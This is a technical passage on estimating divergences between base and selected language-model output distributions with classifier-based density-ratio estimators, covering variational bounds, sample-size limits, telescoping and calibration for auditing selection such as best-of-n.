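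The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan form comes from putting T = 1 + ln ŵ into the KL row of the table:

E_Q[ln ŵ] − (Z − 1) = KL(Q||P) − KL(Q||Q̂) − (Z − 1 − ln Z).

Because ln Z never exceeds Z − 1, the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound is never higher than the Donsker–Varadhan bound. The gap is small when the scale is nearly right (0.005 nats at Z = 1.1), but it grows to 0.31 nats at Z = 2 and 6.7 nats at Z = 10. In *Tighter Variational Representations of f-Divergences via Restriction to Probability Measures*, Ruderman, Reid and colleagues (2012) trace the gap to the tangent-line argument, which doesn't use the fact that the true ratio averages 1 under P. Using that fact tightens the bound for any f-divergence. Birrell and colleagues derive the Donsker–Varadhan form differently, by adding to T the constant that maximizes the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound.

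The table shows how much the three can differ for best-of-16, whose true KL is 1.84 nats. It uses exact averages, so there is no sampling error. The overconfident classifier's logits are all 1.5 times their correct values, and the underconfident classifier's are half their correct values.

| Estimated ratio | Z | Plug-in | Donsker–Varadhan | Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ŵ = w | 1 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
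| Doubled, ŵ = 2w | 2 | 2.53 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Overconfident, ŵ = w^1.5 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.03 |
| Underconfident, ŵ = w^0.5 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 1.67 | 1.45 |

With the overconfident classifier, the plug-in estimate is 1.5 times the true divergence. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate is only 0.08 nats below the true value, because stretching the logits preserves the ranking of answers and changes the shape of Q̂ fairly little. Birrell and colleagues suggest multiplying ln ŵ by the constant that gives the highest bound. In this example, a constant of 2/3 would fully correct the overconfident classifier, and a constant of 2 would fully correct the underconfident one. In their experiments, training converged several times faster with tighter forms of the bound, often nearly ten times faster on high-dimensional problems.

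None of this requires a change in how one trains the classifier. Log loss does not maximise a bound on KL, but as Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, point out, one can learn the ratio by logistic regression and then put it into either form. (Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if independent, and much of the research on these estimators concerns that case.)

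### A fixed test function and fresh samples

An auditor has to estimate the averages above from samples. If the evaluation samples from P and Q were not used to choose T, the average of T over the selected sample minus the average of f*(T) over the base sample has an expected value no higher than D_f(Q||P). For KL, this estimate is the average of ln ŵ over the selected evaluation answers, minus the average of ŵ over the base evaluation answers, plus 1.

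The guarantee holds for any classifier, but only for the expected value of the estimate. A single estimate can exceed the true divergence by chance, and with a perfect classifier it often will. The average can also be far from the typical result. Consider again the phrase that appears in 1% of selected answers and in one base answer in 100 million, which makes the KL divergence 0.13 nats. Suppose a classifier gives the phrase a ratio of a trillion instead of a million and gets everything else right. A sample of 10,000 base answers will almost certainly not contain the phrase, so the estimated Z looks fine and the divergence estimate is about 0.28 nats, given plenty of selected answers. In roughly one evaluation in 10,000, the phrase appears and the estimate falls to about −100 million. The average over all evaluations is about −10,000, which is below the true value as the guarantee requires,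 even though nearly every evaluation overstates the divergence by a factor of about two.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, identify the general problem that events too rare to appear in the sample can dominate the average of an exponential. The more the estimated Z varies, therefore, the less one can trust a single estimate.

Reusing the training data breaks the guarantee, because T then depends on the sample used to evaluate it. Complete memorisation is the worst case, but choosing among classifiers on the evaluation set also biases the estimate upward. Suppose P and Q are identical, and we compare 20 classifiers and report the highest bound. If each has a true bound of zero and an independent, normally distributed sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the reported bound will average 0.19 nats, even though the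 true divergence is zero. The estimator that Nguyen and colleagues analysed has the same bias, since it chooses the function that maximises the sample bound and then reports that maximum. Their convergence results describe what happens as the data grow, but do not guarantee a lower bound at a given sample size.

The Donsker–Varadhan estimate is also biased, even with fresh data. The sample average of ŵ is an unbiased estimate of Z, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. The estimate subtracts this logarithm, so it is too high on average. With the exact ratio for best-of-16 and 100 base answers, the bias is only about 0.04 nats. With a single base answer, the expected estimate would be the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which is 14.1 nats, while the true value is 1.84. Averaging over many small batches does not help, since every batch has the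 same upward bias. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the sampled Donsker–Varadhan estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Their remedy is to replace the logarithm with one of its own tangent lines. For any positive number a,

ln Z ≤ Z/a + ln a − 1,

with equality at a = Z. Subtracting the right-hand side instead of ln Z gives an estimate that is linear in Z, so an unbiased estimate of Z no longer causes any bias. Setting a = 1 gives the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan form. A better choice is to estimate Z on data kept apart from the evaluation set and use that value for a. If it is within about 10% of the truth, the estimate loses only about 0.005 nats compared with the exact Donsker–Varadhan value, and it remains a lower bound in expectation. The multiplier that Birrell and colleagues apply to ln ŵ calls for the same care: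 fit it on separate data, then freeze it.

### A floor without a ceiling

Suppose an auditor finds a lower bound of 2 nats, with negligible sampling error. The KL divergence is then at least 2 nats even if the classifier's ratios are wrong, so selection has changed the distribution substantially. If the bound is instead 0.02 nats, the two distributions may be nearly the same, or the classifier may have missed the difference, perhaps because its class of functions is too restricted to express it.

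By the identity for KL, the classifier's lower bound falls short of KL(Q||P) by KL(Q||Q̂). More analysis of the same classifier cannot determine this gap, because it is another divergence between distributions that the auditor knows only through samples and an estimated ratio. The auditor could train a second classifier to tell selected answers from reweighted base answers. If it finds a difference, its lower bound can be added to the first, and the total is still a lower bound on KL(Q||P). If it finds none, it may still have missed a difference, as the first classifier may have.

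The KL divergence equals the average of −ln P over selected answers minus the entropy of Q. Access to the base model's probabilities makes the first term easy to estimate, but not the second. Fitting a model to Q and measuring its average log loss can only overstate the entropy in expectation, a property that McAllester and Stratos use to estimate entropies, so subtracting that loss gives another lower bound on the divergence. Poole and colleagues give upper bounds on mutual information, but these require a known conditional density, not just samples from it.

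The guarantees about rare failures and average scores described earlier all require an upper bound on the divergence, but a classifier gives a lower bound. Using that lower bound in one of the formulas can make a heavily selected system look safe. The classifier estimate is suited to showing that the divergence is large. For example, a large estimate can refute a vendor's claim that a filter barely changes the outputs, but a small one can't confirm it.

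Knowing how the selection works can give an upper bound on the divergence. For a filter, the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of one over the acceptance rate, however complex the filter's criteria are, so computing the bound requires measuring only that rate.

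## How many samples a large divergence needs

The lower bounds above hold on average over many evaluations. An auditor has only one set of samples and wants a lower bound that is very unlikely to exceed the true divergence. The number of base samples limits how large such a bound can be, and the limit grows only logarithmically.

### The ln N limit

Suppose a filter passes one base answer in a million, which makes its KL divergence 13.8 nats. An auditor who collects 10,000 base answers will almost certainly find none that the filter would pass. The same is true of a filter that passes one in 10^20, whose KL divergence is 46 nats. The base samples look the same in both cases, so a lower bound that must hold in both cannot be as high as 46 nats.

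McAllester and Stratos prove a general version of this. It applies to any method that computes a lower bound on the KL divergence from N base samples, provided the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every P and Q. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the bound is then at most ln N. For a method with a 99% guarantee, this happens at least 96% of the time. The result holds even if the auditor knows Q exactly.

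The proof uses a decoy base distribution that contains a trace of Q:

P′ = (1 − 1/N)·P + (1/N)·Q.

Since P′ is at least Q/N everywhere, the ratio Q/P′ never exceeds N, and the KL divergence from P′ to Q is at most ln N. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4, N samples from P′ all come from the P part, and in that case they have the same distribution as N samples from P. If the method returned more than ln N on samples from P with probability above 4δ, it would therefore do so on samples from P′ with probability above δ. Those values would be too high for P′, which contradicts the guarantee.

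With one million base samples, the largest divergence that can be certified is 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits. Doubling the number of base samples raises this limit by one bit. Certifying a divergence of 20 nats would take at least 485 million base samples.

Extra selected samples do not raise the limit, which is ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, for 10,000 base answers. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the theorem for n samples from each distribution, with the same limit of ln n. An earlier theorem, published with a neural estimator called MINE, implied that far fewer samples were enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos traced this result to an error in the proof, which applied a bound for a variable with a limited range to the exponential of that variable.

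The limit applies only to methods that must work for all distributions and know P only through samples. Someone who can compute the base model's probabilities can avoid it by fitting a second model to the selected answers, which gives a lower bound on the divergence without any base samples. If the log probabilities are bounded, the sampling error of this lower bound shrinks with the square root of the number of selected answers, so a few thousand answers could support a bound of a hundred nats.

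For best-of-n, the limit matters little to whoever runs the selection, because the KL divergence is always below ln n and producing a single winner already takes n base answers. Additional training can move a model much further from its base. The KL divergence of a long text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so an average shift of 0.1 nats per token over 500 tokens adds up to 50 nats. Certifying that divergence from samples would take about 5 × 10^21 base answers.

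### The density chasm

The theorem concerns guarantees, and an auditor might accept an estimate without one. Even then, a classifier has trouble learning the ratio when the two distributions are far apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* and demonstrate it in an example with almost no other source of error.

Rhodes and colleagues tested a classifier on two normal distributions centred at zero. The base distribution has a standard deviation of 1, and the selected one has a standard deviation of one millionth. The true log ratio is 13.8 − a·x², with a equal to 5 × 10^11, and the KL divergence is 13.3 nats. They gave the classifier the correct formula and constant, which left only a to learn, and searched for its best value on a grid. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the value with the lowest log loss was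 still far from the true one.

The positions of the samples explain why. The selected samples all lie within about 0.000004 of zero, while the nearest base sample is typically about 0.0001 away. The ideal classifier's output crosses 50% at 0.0000053, but a classifier that crosses 50% anywhere in the gap separates the samples perfectly, so a can be wrong by a factor of several hundred without mislabelling any sample. Log loss is lower towards the far side of the gap, because moving the crossing point outward makes the classifier more confident about selected samples and barely increases the loss on base samples until it nears one of them. A classifier that crossed at 0.0001 would give a point 0.00002 from zero a ratio of about 575,000, when the true ratio there is below 10^−80.

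In these experiments, error decreased only linearly as sample size increased exponentially. Rhodes and colleagues found the same behaviour when they replaced log loss with either the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan objective or a squared-error loss.

Their rule of thumb is that a single classifier usually works well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats and is often severely inaccurate above that. Training on log loss does little to increase logits that are already large. A logit of 20 on a selected answer gives a loss of only about 2 × 10^−9, so raising it to 200 would reduce the loss by almost nothing. A divergence below 20 nats doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since their own example fails at 13.3. How large a divergence a classifier can handle depends on the number of samples and on how well its form suits the true ratio.

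### The normaliser is noisy even when the ratio is exact

Suppose the auditor somehow obtains the exact ratio. The lower bounds still require an estimate of Z from base samples. Song and Ermon prove that the variance of this estimate grows at least exponentially with the KL divergence. The variance of w under P is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of w under Q, minus one. An average is at least the exponential of the average logarithm, so the chi-squared divergence is at least e^KL − 1. With N base samples, therefore,

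variance of the estimated Z ≥ (e^KL − 1)/N.

The table compares this requirement with the ln N limit.

| KL (nats) | Base samples at which ln N reaches the KL | Fewest base samples for a standard error of 0.1 in Z |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 640 |
| 5 | 149 | 14,700 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 485 million | 49 billion |
| 50 | 5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^23 |

For the two normal distributions above, with 10,000 base samples and the exact ratio, the estimated Z has a standard deviation of 8.4 around its true value of 1. In about 96% of evaluations, no base sample lands close enough to zero to have a ratio above 1, and the estimated Z is practically 0. The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimate is then about 14.3 nats, which is 1 nat too high. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate subtracts the logarithm of the estimated Z, so it is typically near 3,800 nats.

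To remedy this, Song and Ermon clip the ratio to the range e^−τ to e^τ when estimating Z, for a chosen τ, so the logarithm of the estimate lies between −τ and τ. In the example, τ = 5 would lower the typical Donsker–Varadhan estimate from 3,800 nats to 18.3. On their benchmark problems, clipping reduced the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude compared with the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimate, with similar bias. However, the clipped estimate is no longer a lower bound.

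Song and Ermon also checked whether estimators satisfy rules that hold whatever the true value is. For instance, two independent pairs of variables carry exactly twice the mutual information of one pair. They tested this on images of handwritten digits and small photographs by estimating how much information the top rows of an image carry about the whole. Using two independent images should have doubled the estimates, but the classifier-style estimates hardly changed when many rows were visible. Estimates from methods that modelled the densities doubled almost perfectly, but those methods failed other tests when there was little mutual information. None of the estimators passed every test.

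An auditor can use the doubling test without knowing the true divergence. The auditor pairs up independent base answers, does the same with independent selected answers, and trains a second classifier on the pairs. The KL divergence between the pairs is exactly twice the divergence between single answers, so if the estimate barely changes, the classifier has probably saturated.

### Large errors on learned representations

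*Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed, 2018) compared classifier estimates with a numerical calculation that needs much more computation. The paper studied variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress images into short codes, and estimated how far the distribution of codes was from the simple distribution that the design assumes. For a model of coloured digits with 50-number codes, the numerical calculation gave 12.3 nats, while three classifiers gave between 2.3 and 3.3. For a model of celebrity faces with 100-number codes, the calculation gave 100.3 nats, while six classifiers gave between 14.8 and 19.0.

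Two more classifiers, trained with noise added to their internal activations, gave 25,813 nats on the digits and 720,141 on the faces. Rosca and colleagues averaged the logits directly, with no correction for Z, so nothing prevented an overconfident classifier from overestimating the divergence. The digits result is more worrying for an auditor because the classifiers found only about a quarter of the divergence, even though it was 12.3 nats, well within the 20-nat rule. The distribution of codes is a complicated mixture with a component for every training image, so some of the shortfall may come from the classifier's form and would remain with unlimited data.

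In the same paper, Rosca and colleagues tested whether a poor estimate can still be useful for training. They adjusted one normal distribution to match another, using only a classifier's estimate of the density ratio, and tracked the true KL divergence. In 1 and 10 dimensions the true divergence fell, although the classifier's estimates of it were inaccurate. In 1,000 dimensions training failed, even with a classifier of 100 million parameters. For 100 dimensions, the text reports failure, but the figure captions describe convergence under some settings. Training depends on finding a direction that reduces the divergence, and a classifier can get the direction right even when its estimate of the divergence's size is badly wrong. A penalty based on a classifier may therefore restrain a model even when the penalty's value in nats is too inaccurate to report.

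### Telescoping

Rhodes and colleagues proposed to cross the chasm in short steps. They place intermediate distributions R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ between Q and P and write

Q/P = (Q/R₁)·(R₁/R₂)· … ·(Rₖ/P).

A separate classifier estimates each factor, and the sum of the logarithms estimates ln w. If neighbouring distributions are close, their samples are hard to tell apart, so each classifier can reduce its loss only by learning the ratio properly. Rhodes and colleagues create the intermediate samples by blending a random sample from Q with one from P, using more of P at each step. A log loss near zero on any step suggests that the two distributions there are still too far apart, and that the chain needs more or differently spaced steps.

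In the example with two normal distributions, telescoping with three intermediate distributions did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In a harder test with normal distributions in up to 320 dimensions, the single classifier became severely inaccurate when the divergence exceeded 20 nats, while telescoping remained accurate up to 80.

That test used 100,000 training samples, for which ln N is only 11.5. The estimate of 80 nats does not contradict the theorem, because it carried no distribution-free guarantee. The true log ratio and each classifier were quadratic functions, so the coefficients a classifier learned in one region were correct everywhere. Telescoping made the coefficients easier to learn, but it did not supply any base samples from the region where the selected samples lie.

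The KL divergence is an average over selected samples, so every classifier in the chain has to be accurate on samples from Q, although only the classifier at that end of the chain was trained on any. Srivastava, Han, Xu, Rhodes and Gutmann (2023) made this the central objection to telescoping in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*. They placed three intermediate distributions between two narrow, well-separated normal distributions. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on the samples it was trained on, but not on samples from the two ends, and the product of their ratios was also wrong.

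### One classifier with more than two classes

Srivastava and colleagues replace the chain with a single classifier that assigns each sample to P, Q or one of several auxiliary distributions. If every class has the same number of samples, the classifier's probability for Q divided by its probability for P estimates w. The auxiliary distributions should overlap both P and Q, so that the classifier also has training data in the gap between them. For one-dimensional problems, they use a single auxiliary distribution, a Cauchy, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails.

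They tested the methods on normal distributions whose KL divergence they could calculate. All figures below are in nats.

| Problem | True KL | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multi-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200.3 | 21.7 | 136.1 | 203.3 |
| 1 dimension, further apart | 355.8 | 20.2 | 208.1 | 360.4 |
| 40 dimensions, equal means | 20 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 18.8 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 120.0 |
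| 320 dimensions, equal means | 80 | 23.5 | 72.9 | 87.8 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 24.9 | 100.2 | 217.1 |

The single classifier's estimates stay between 20 and 30 nats for every true value from 80 to 356. So if an auditor gets about 20 nats from one classifier, the true figure could be almost anything larger. The multi-class method is much closer, but it overestimates in four of the six cases, once by 20%. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on its error in either direction.

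The one-dimensional results also show how heavily the estimates depend on the assumptions. In the first row, the selected samples lie 20 standard deviations from the centre of the base distribution, where no base sample will ever land. The multi-class method gave the same answer with as few as 1,000 samples because its quadratic functions were exactly right for normal distributions, so a good fit near the centre determined the value 20 standard deviations out. If the real base distribution had a small bump there, the KL divergence would be far smaller, but the samples would look the same.

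Srivastava and colleagues tested cases where the quadratic form was wrong, using Student's t-distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal. The estimates were still reasonable: 49.0 nats in 160 dimensions, where the true value was 51.3, and 113.5 nats in 320 dimensions, where it was 103.1. But those distributions are smooth and have a single peak, which may not be true of distributions over text.

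They argue that their method avoids the distribution-shift problem because its ratio is correct wherever any class has samples, but this holds only for the ideal classifier with unlimited data. With finite data, a selected sample does little to determine how small the probability of class P should be, because changing that probability from e^−50 to e^−100 alters the log loss on the sample by only about 10^−22. The auxiliary samples help determine the shape of the functions, but estimating the most extreme ratios still requires extrapolation.

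### Continuous paths

If more steps make each comparison easier, one can also let their number go to infinity. Let p_t be a family of distributions that moves smoothly from P at t = 0 to Q at t = 1. Then

ln w(y) = the integral from t = 0 to t = 1 of the rate of change of ln p_t(y).

That rate of change is called the time score. A network can learn it from samples along the path, so no one has to compute p_t. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as often more accurate than direct comparison when the distributions are far apart, but slow, because the network must be evaluated many times for each ratio. According to the paper's survey, work in 2025 concentrated on choosing better paths and on training objectives that are faster or less noisy.

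The paper's own method avoids repeated network evaluations by writing the time score as a sum of terms, each the product of a learned function of the sample and a fixed function of time. The integrals of the time functions are known in advance, so one pass through the network gives the whole log ratio. On tabular data, this was up to 68 times faster than methods that evaluate the network 75 times. The analysis assumes that every p_t stays above some positive constant over the whole space, which rules out regions where one of the distributions has zero density.

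Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, describe a difficulty that intermediate distributions don't remove. Suppose we know the exact ratio and only need to average its logarithm over N selected samples. They prove that any confidence interval valid for all distributions will still, with high probability, be at least as wide as the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, divided by N. The reason is similar to the decoy argument, because one selected sample in N could be an ordinary base sample without this being detectable from the data.

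For best-of-16 and 1,000 winners, this minimum width is only 0.014 nats. For best-of-60,000 it is 60 nats, six times the divergence itself, because the average log ratio of an ordinary base answer is then about −60,000. An auditor can avoid most of this width by setting a floor on the log ratios, such as −5, before computing the bound. The bound remains valid because it holds for any test function, and the floor lowers it little because very few winners have log ratios below −5.

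Amalanshu and colleagues also propose bending the path so that training includes more samples from the distribution on which the ratio will be averaged. Their tests are closer to text than the others. They took embeddings of encyclopedia articles (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), compressed them to 64 dimensions, and fitted a model with computable probabilities to get a reference value. The KL divergences ranged from about 0.8 to 19 nats. Bending the path reduced the average error for most methods.

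### Intermediate distributions for text and selection

Samples can be blended by averaging if they are lists of numbers, but not if they are text answers. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues take some coordinates from one sample and the rest from the other. This worked on grids of handwritten characters, recovering a mutual information of about 35 nats. Mixing the words of two answers this way would mostly produce gibberish, which a classifier could easily tell from real text, so the first step away from either distribution would probably create another large divergence. Blending embeddings avoids this problem, but the result then covers only the differences that the embedding preserves.

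Selection processes often produce intermediate distributions of real text. The rest of this section is inferred from the formulas and from how these methods work, not from experiments.

For best-of-n, the obvious intermediate distributions use smaller values of n. The ratio of best-of-2n to best-of-n is 2u^n, where u is again the answer's quantile. This ratio never exceeds 2, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is ln 2 − ½, or 0.19 nats, for every n. Sixteen doublings lead from the base distribution to best-of-65,536, which is 10.1 nats from the base, and none of the sixteen pairs is easy for a classifier to separate.

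The distribution-shift objection applies here too. Nearly all winners of best-of-65,536 come from the top 0.01% of base answers, and the classifier that compares best-of-2 with the base was trained on almost no such answers. The true ratio in that region is close to 2, so extrapolation should work if the top answers resemble other good answers. It may fail if they score highly because of a flaw in the scorer that only very unusual answers trigger, which is the case an auditor most wants to catch. Anyone who can run the selection at every n can usually calculate the divergence directly, so the chain may be most useful for testing estimators on real text where the divergence is known.

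For further training, saved checkpoints could serve as the intermediate distributions in the chain. Each checkpoint generates real text, and saving often keeps consecutive checkpoints similar. But a developer who has a language model's checkpoints normally has its token probabilities too, and can compute the ratio without a classifier. The chain would be more useful for pipelines of several models, or for the situations that a system brings about in its environment, where even the developer cannot compute the ratio.

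A filter that works in stages is easier still to measure, because the acceptance rates multiply. Suppose six stages each pass a tenth of the answers that reach them. An auditor who checked 1,000 answers at each stage would estimate the total divergence of 13.8 nats with a standard error of about a quarter of a nat. The ln N limit does not apply, since the survivors of each stage supply samples from distributions other than P. The vendor still has to write 100 million answers for 1,000 to reach the last stage, but the auditor examines only 6,000.

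An outsider who has only base and selected answers can still mix the two sets. Let M be a mixture with a share λ of selected answers and 1 − λ of base answers. The KL divergence from M to Q never exceeds the divergence from P to Q, so a lower bound on the first is also a lower bound on the second. The ratio Q/M cannot exceed 1/λ, which limits the noise. With λ = 1/100 and 10,000 samples from M, the standard error of Z for the exact ratio is at most 0.1, but the divergence from M cannot exceed ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Lowering λ raises both this limit and the noise, and at λ = 1/N the mixture is the decoy from McAllester and Stratos's proof.

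## Calibration and what it does not guarantee

Even with many samples and good overlap between the distributions, an estimate can be wrong because the classifier's probabilities are systematically wrong. A classifier is calibrated if, among the answers it gives a 70% probability of coming from the selected sample, about 70% do, and likewise for every other probability. An overconfident classifier may rank answers correctly, but its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

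### What overconfidence does to the estimate

In the earlier comparison of KL estimators, the overconfident classifier's logits for best-of-16 were 1.5 times their correct values. Its plug-in estimate was 2.75 nats, while the true KL was 1.84. Subtracting ln Z lowered the estimate to 1.75.

The same error distorts the estimate of the chi-squared divergence much more. The plug-in estimate is 25.6, while the true value is 7.26. Dividing ŵ by Z = 2.72 before computing the estimate reduces it to 8.8, which is still too high, so normalising doesn't guarantee a lower bound for chi-squared, although it does for KL. The test function T = 2(ŵ − 1) gives a valid but useless lower bound of −36.9. The formula of Birrell and colleagues, which rescales and shifts the same ŵ to make the bound as high as possible, gives 6.98.

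The normalised ratio ŵ/Z is 23.5·u^22.5, which would be the ratio for best-of-n with n = 23.5 if n could be a fraction. It averages 1 under the base distribution, as a true ratio must, but it is 47% too high for the top answer and too low by a factor of about 120 for the median answer.

### Checks and repairs

Besides checking that Z is close to 1, an auditor can average 1/ŵ over held-out selected answers. For the true ratio, this average is also 1 if everything P can produce can also appear in Q. A filter breaks that condition, and the average then equals the acceptance rate. For example, if only the top sixteenth of answers survives, 1/w is 1/16 for every survivor.

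For best-of-16, the first check works well. With 1,000 base answers and the exact ratio, the standard error of Z is about 0.09, so a value of 2.72 stands out. The average of 1/ŵ is much less reliable because it depends mostly on a few mediocre winners with very large values of 1/w. With 1,000 winners, this average is typically about 0.4 even when the ratio is exact.

Passing the first check is not enough, as the best-of-23.5 example shows. Particle physicists estimate density ratios in much the same way to compare theories with collision data. In *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*, Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026) divide each learned ratio by its average over the reference sample, but warn that this "does not repair local classifier bias". They still require calibration checks, agreement among separately trained classifiers,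 reweighting tests in several dimensions, and comparisons with independent simulations.

A reliability curve shows where the classifier's probabilities are wrong. The auditor groups held-out answers by the probability the classifier gave them and plots the share in each group that came from the selected sample. For the overconfident classifier above, about 77% of the answers given a probability of 86% would be selected ones, as would about 12% of those given 5%. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes correcting the trained classifier's output with an increasing function defined from this curve. The paper notes that this correction is possible even when the learned ratio is a poor approximation of the true one, so a good reliability curve is weak evidence that the ratios are right.

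The curve is also hard to read near 100%, where tiny errors in the probability become large errors in the ratio. The classifier that gave a rare phrase a ratio of a trillion instead of a million was off by only one part in a million in probability, but this doubled the KL estimate. Plotting logits instead of probabilities makes such errors easier to see if enough answers fall in the extreme groups.

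Recalibration can add errors. In *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025) tested a method that Cranmer and colleagues proposed in 2015. The method estimates the density of the classifier's scores in each sample and divides one density by the other. In three two-dimensional tests with equal samples, the mean squared error of the log ratio was 0.04 to 0.12 without the method and 0.2 to 1.3 with it. The method also produced some infinite estimates. A likely cause is division by a small estimated density, a problem that using a classifier was meant to avoid.

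The answers used for recalibration must also be separate from those used for the final estimate. Suppose P and Q are identical, and an auditor recalibrates in 20 groups using 1,000 answers from each distribution, then averages ln ŵ over the same answers. The estimate will average about 0.02 nats instead of zero.

Reweighting tests check more than the scores, because if ŵ is right, base answers weighted by ŵ should match selected answers in every respect. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024), from an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, compares weighted and target events on several quantities, including one that the classifiers never saw in training. It also describes training an independent classifier, possibly a larger network than the one under test, to separate the two sets. If the reweighting were perfect, this classifier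 would have an AUC of 0.5, meaning that it would rank a random target event above a random reweighted one half the time. *Neural simulation-based inference of the Higgs trilinear self-coupling via off-shell Higgs production* (2025) can use a stricter standard, because theory supplies the ratio for each simulated collision before detector effects. It compares reweighting by the learned ratio with reweighting by the theoretical one.

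These tests lose power as the divergence grows, because a few base answers receive most of the weight. With the exact ratio for best-of-16, 1,000 weighted base answers give only about as much information as 120 selected ones. For best-of-60,000, they would give less information than a single selected answer.

### Unequal samples and poor overlap

Correcting the odds for class sizes is exact for an ideal classifier, but Awaya and colleagues explain why it can fail for a real one. Boosting builds a classifier by adding many small decision trees. It typically starts from a probability of 50% for every answer and stops early to avoid overfitting, so its estimates stay close to 50%. With 9,000 base answers and 1,000 selected ones, the correction turns a probability of 50% into a ratio of 9, although identical distributions have a ratio of 1. If training stopped immediately, the plug-in KL would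 be ln 9, or 2.2 nats, even for identical distributions. Subtracting ln Z would remove this constant error.

The remedy is to give the two classes equal total weight during training. For boosting with the exponential loss, this means minimising the average of √ŵ over base answers plus the average of 1/√ŵ over selected ones, which Awaya and colleagues call the balancing loss. In one test, moving from 5,000 samples of each kind to a 9,000–1,000 split raised the error of ordinary boosting from 0.047 to 0.118. With the balancing loss, the error rose from 0.036 to 0.068. Some increase is unavoidable because one sample is now a fifth of its original size.

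Unequal samples can also produce a few extreme ratios. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) handles this by repeatedly drawing balanced subsamples, training a classifier on each, and averaging the log ratios. It also limits the extreme values, which may introduce a small bias. Averaging log ratios suits the Donsker–Varadhan estimate because that estimate is a concave function of ln ŵ, so the averaged log ratios give an estimate at least as high as the average of the separate estimates.

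Poor overlap is harder to repair. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) warns that log ratios become extreme where the two distributions share little support, and it suggests plotting histograms of the log ratios as a check. Histograms that don't overlap suggest this problem.

Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, avoid the explosion by estimating a different quantity. They divide one density by the even mixture of both. In the notation used here, the relative density ratio is

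Q/((P + Q)/2) = 2w/(1 + w).

As the log-loss calculation showed, this ratio is twice the output of an ideal balanced classifier, so it never exceeds 2. Xu and colleagues use it to judge image generators and models of gut bacteria by finding which samples a model produces too often or too rarely, and a bounded ratio works well for that.

The squared Hellinger distance between one distribution and the equal mixture of the two can serve as an overall score. It cannot exceed 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.2929, and it is less suited to measuring a large divergence because it levels off, as accuracy and log loss do. For best-of-n, the score is 0.19 at n = 16, 0.28 at n = 256 and 0.2928 at n = 60,000. Near the upper limit, a tiny error in the score corresponds to an error of several nats in KL divergence.

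### Why a calibrated classifier cannot overstate the divergence

Perfect calibration does guarantee something. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a balanced pool, and let p(s) and q(s) be the shares of base and selected answers that receive the score s. Of all the answers with score s, a fraction q(s)/(p(s) + q(s)) are selected ones. Calibration means that this fraction equals s, so

ŵ = s/(1 − s) = q(s)/p(s).

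The estimated ratio is therefore the true density ratio of the two score distributions. Averaging ln ŵ over selected answers gives exactly the KL divergence between those distributions. The normaliser Z is 1, so the three KL estimators agree.

This divergence can't exceed the true one. The ratio q(s)/p(s) is the average of w over base answers with score s. For a convex function f, f of an average is at most the average of f, so within each score group f(ŵ) is at most the average of f(w). Averaging over all the groups gives

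D_f(score distributions) ≤ D_f(Q||P).

The argument holds for every f-divergence, including chi-squared. Xu and colleagues prove the related result that no function of the outputs can produce two distributions further apart than P and Q, and that the density ratio attains this maximum.

The shortfall arises when the classifier gives the same score to answers with different true ratios. In best-of-16, a classifier that only distinguishes answers above the 83rd percentile from those below it is calibrated if it assigns the first group an 85% probability of being selected and the second group 6%. Its estimate would be 1.49 nats, while the true divergence is 1.84 nats. A calibrated classifier that uses only the length of each answer estimates the divergence between the two length distributions. A classifier that always outputs one half is also calibrated, because half of the pool is selected,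 but its estimate is zero however much P and Q differ.

### Being right about groups as well as scores

A classifier can also be calibrated when its errors in different groups cancel. Suppose half of the base answers concern medicine and half concern law, and selection makes the medical ones 1.5 times as common and the legal ones half as common. A classifier that always gives a probability of one half is wrong about both groups, but its errors cancel.

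Gopalan and colleagues therefore looked in 2021 for guarantees that hold for every set in a chosen collection, such as all the sets that a shallow decision tree can define. They first give cryptographic reasons why no efficient method can get the ratio right for every output. Their weakest requirement, multiaccuracy, is that the implied distribution Q̂ gives each set C in the collection about the same probability as Q does. This makes ŵ correct on average over the base answers in each set.

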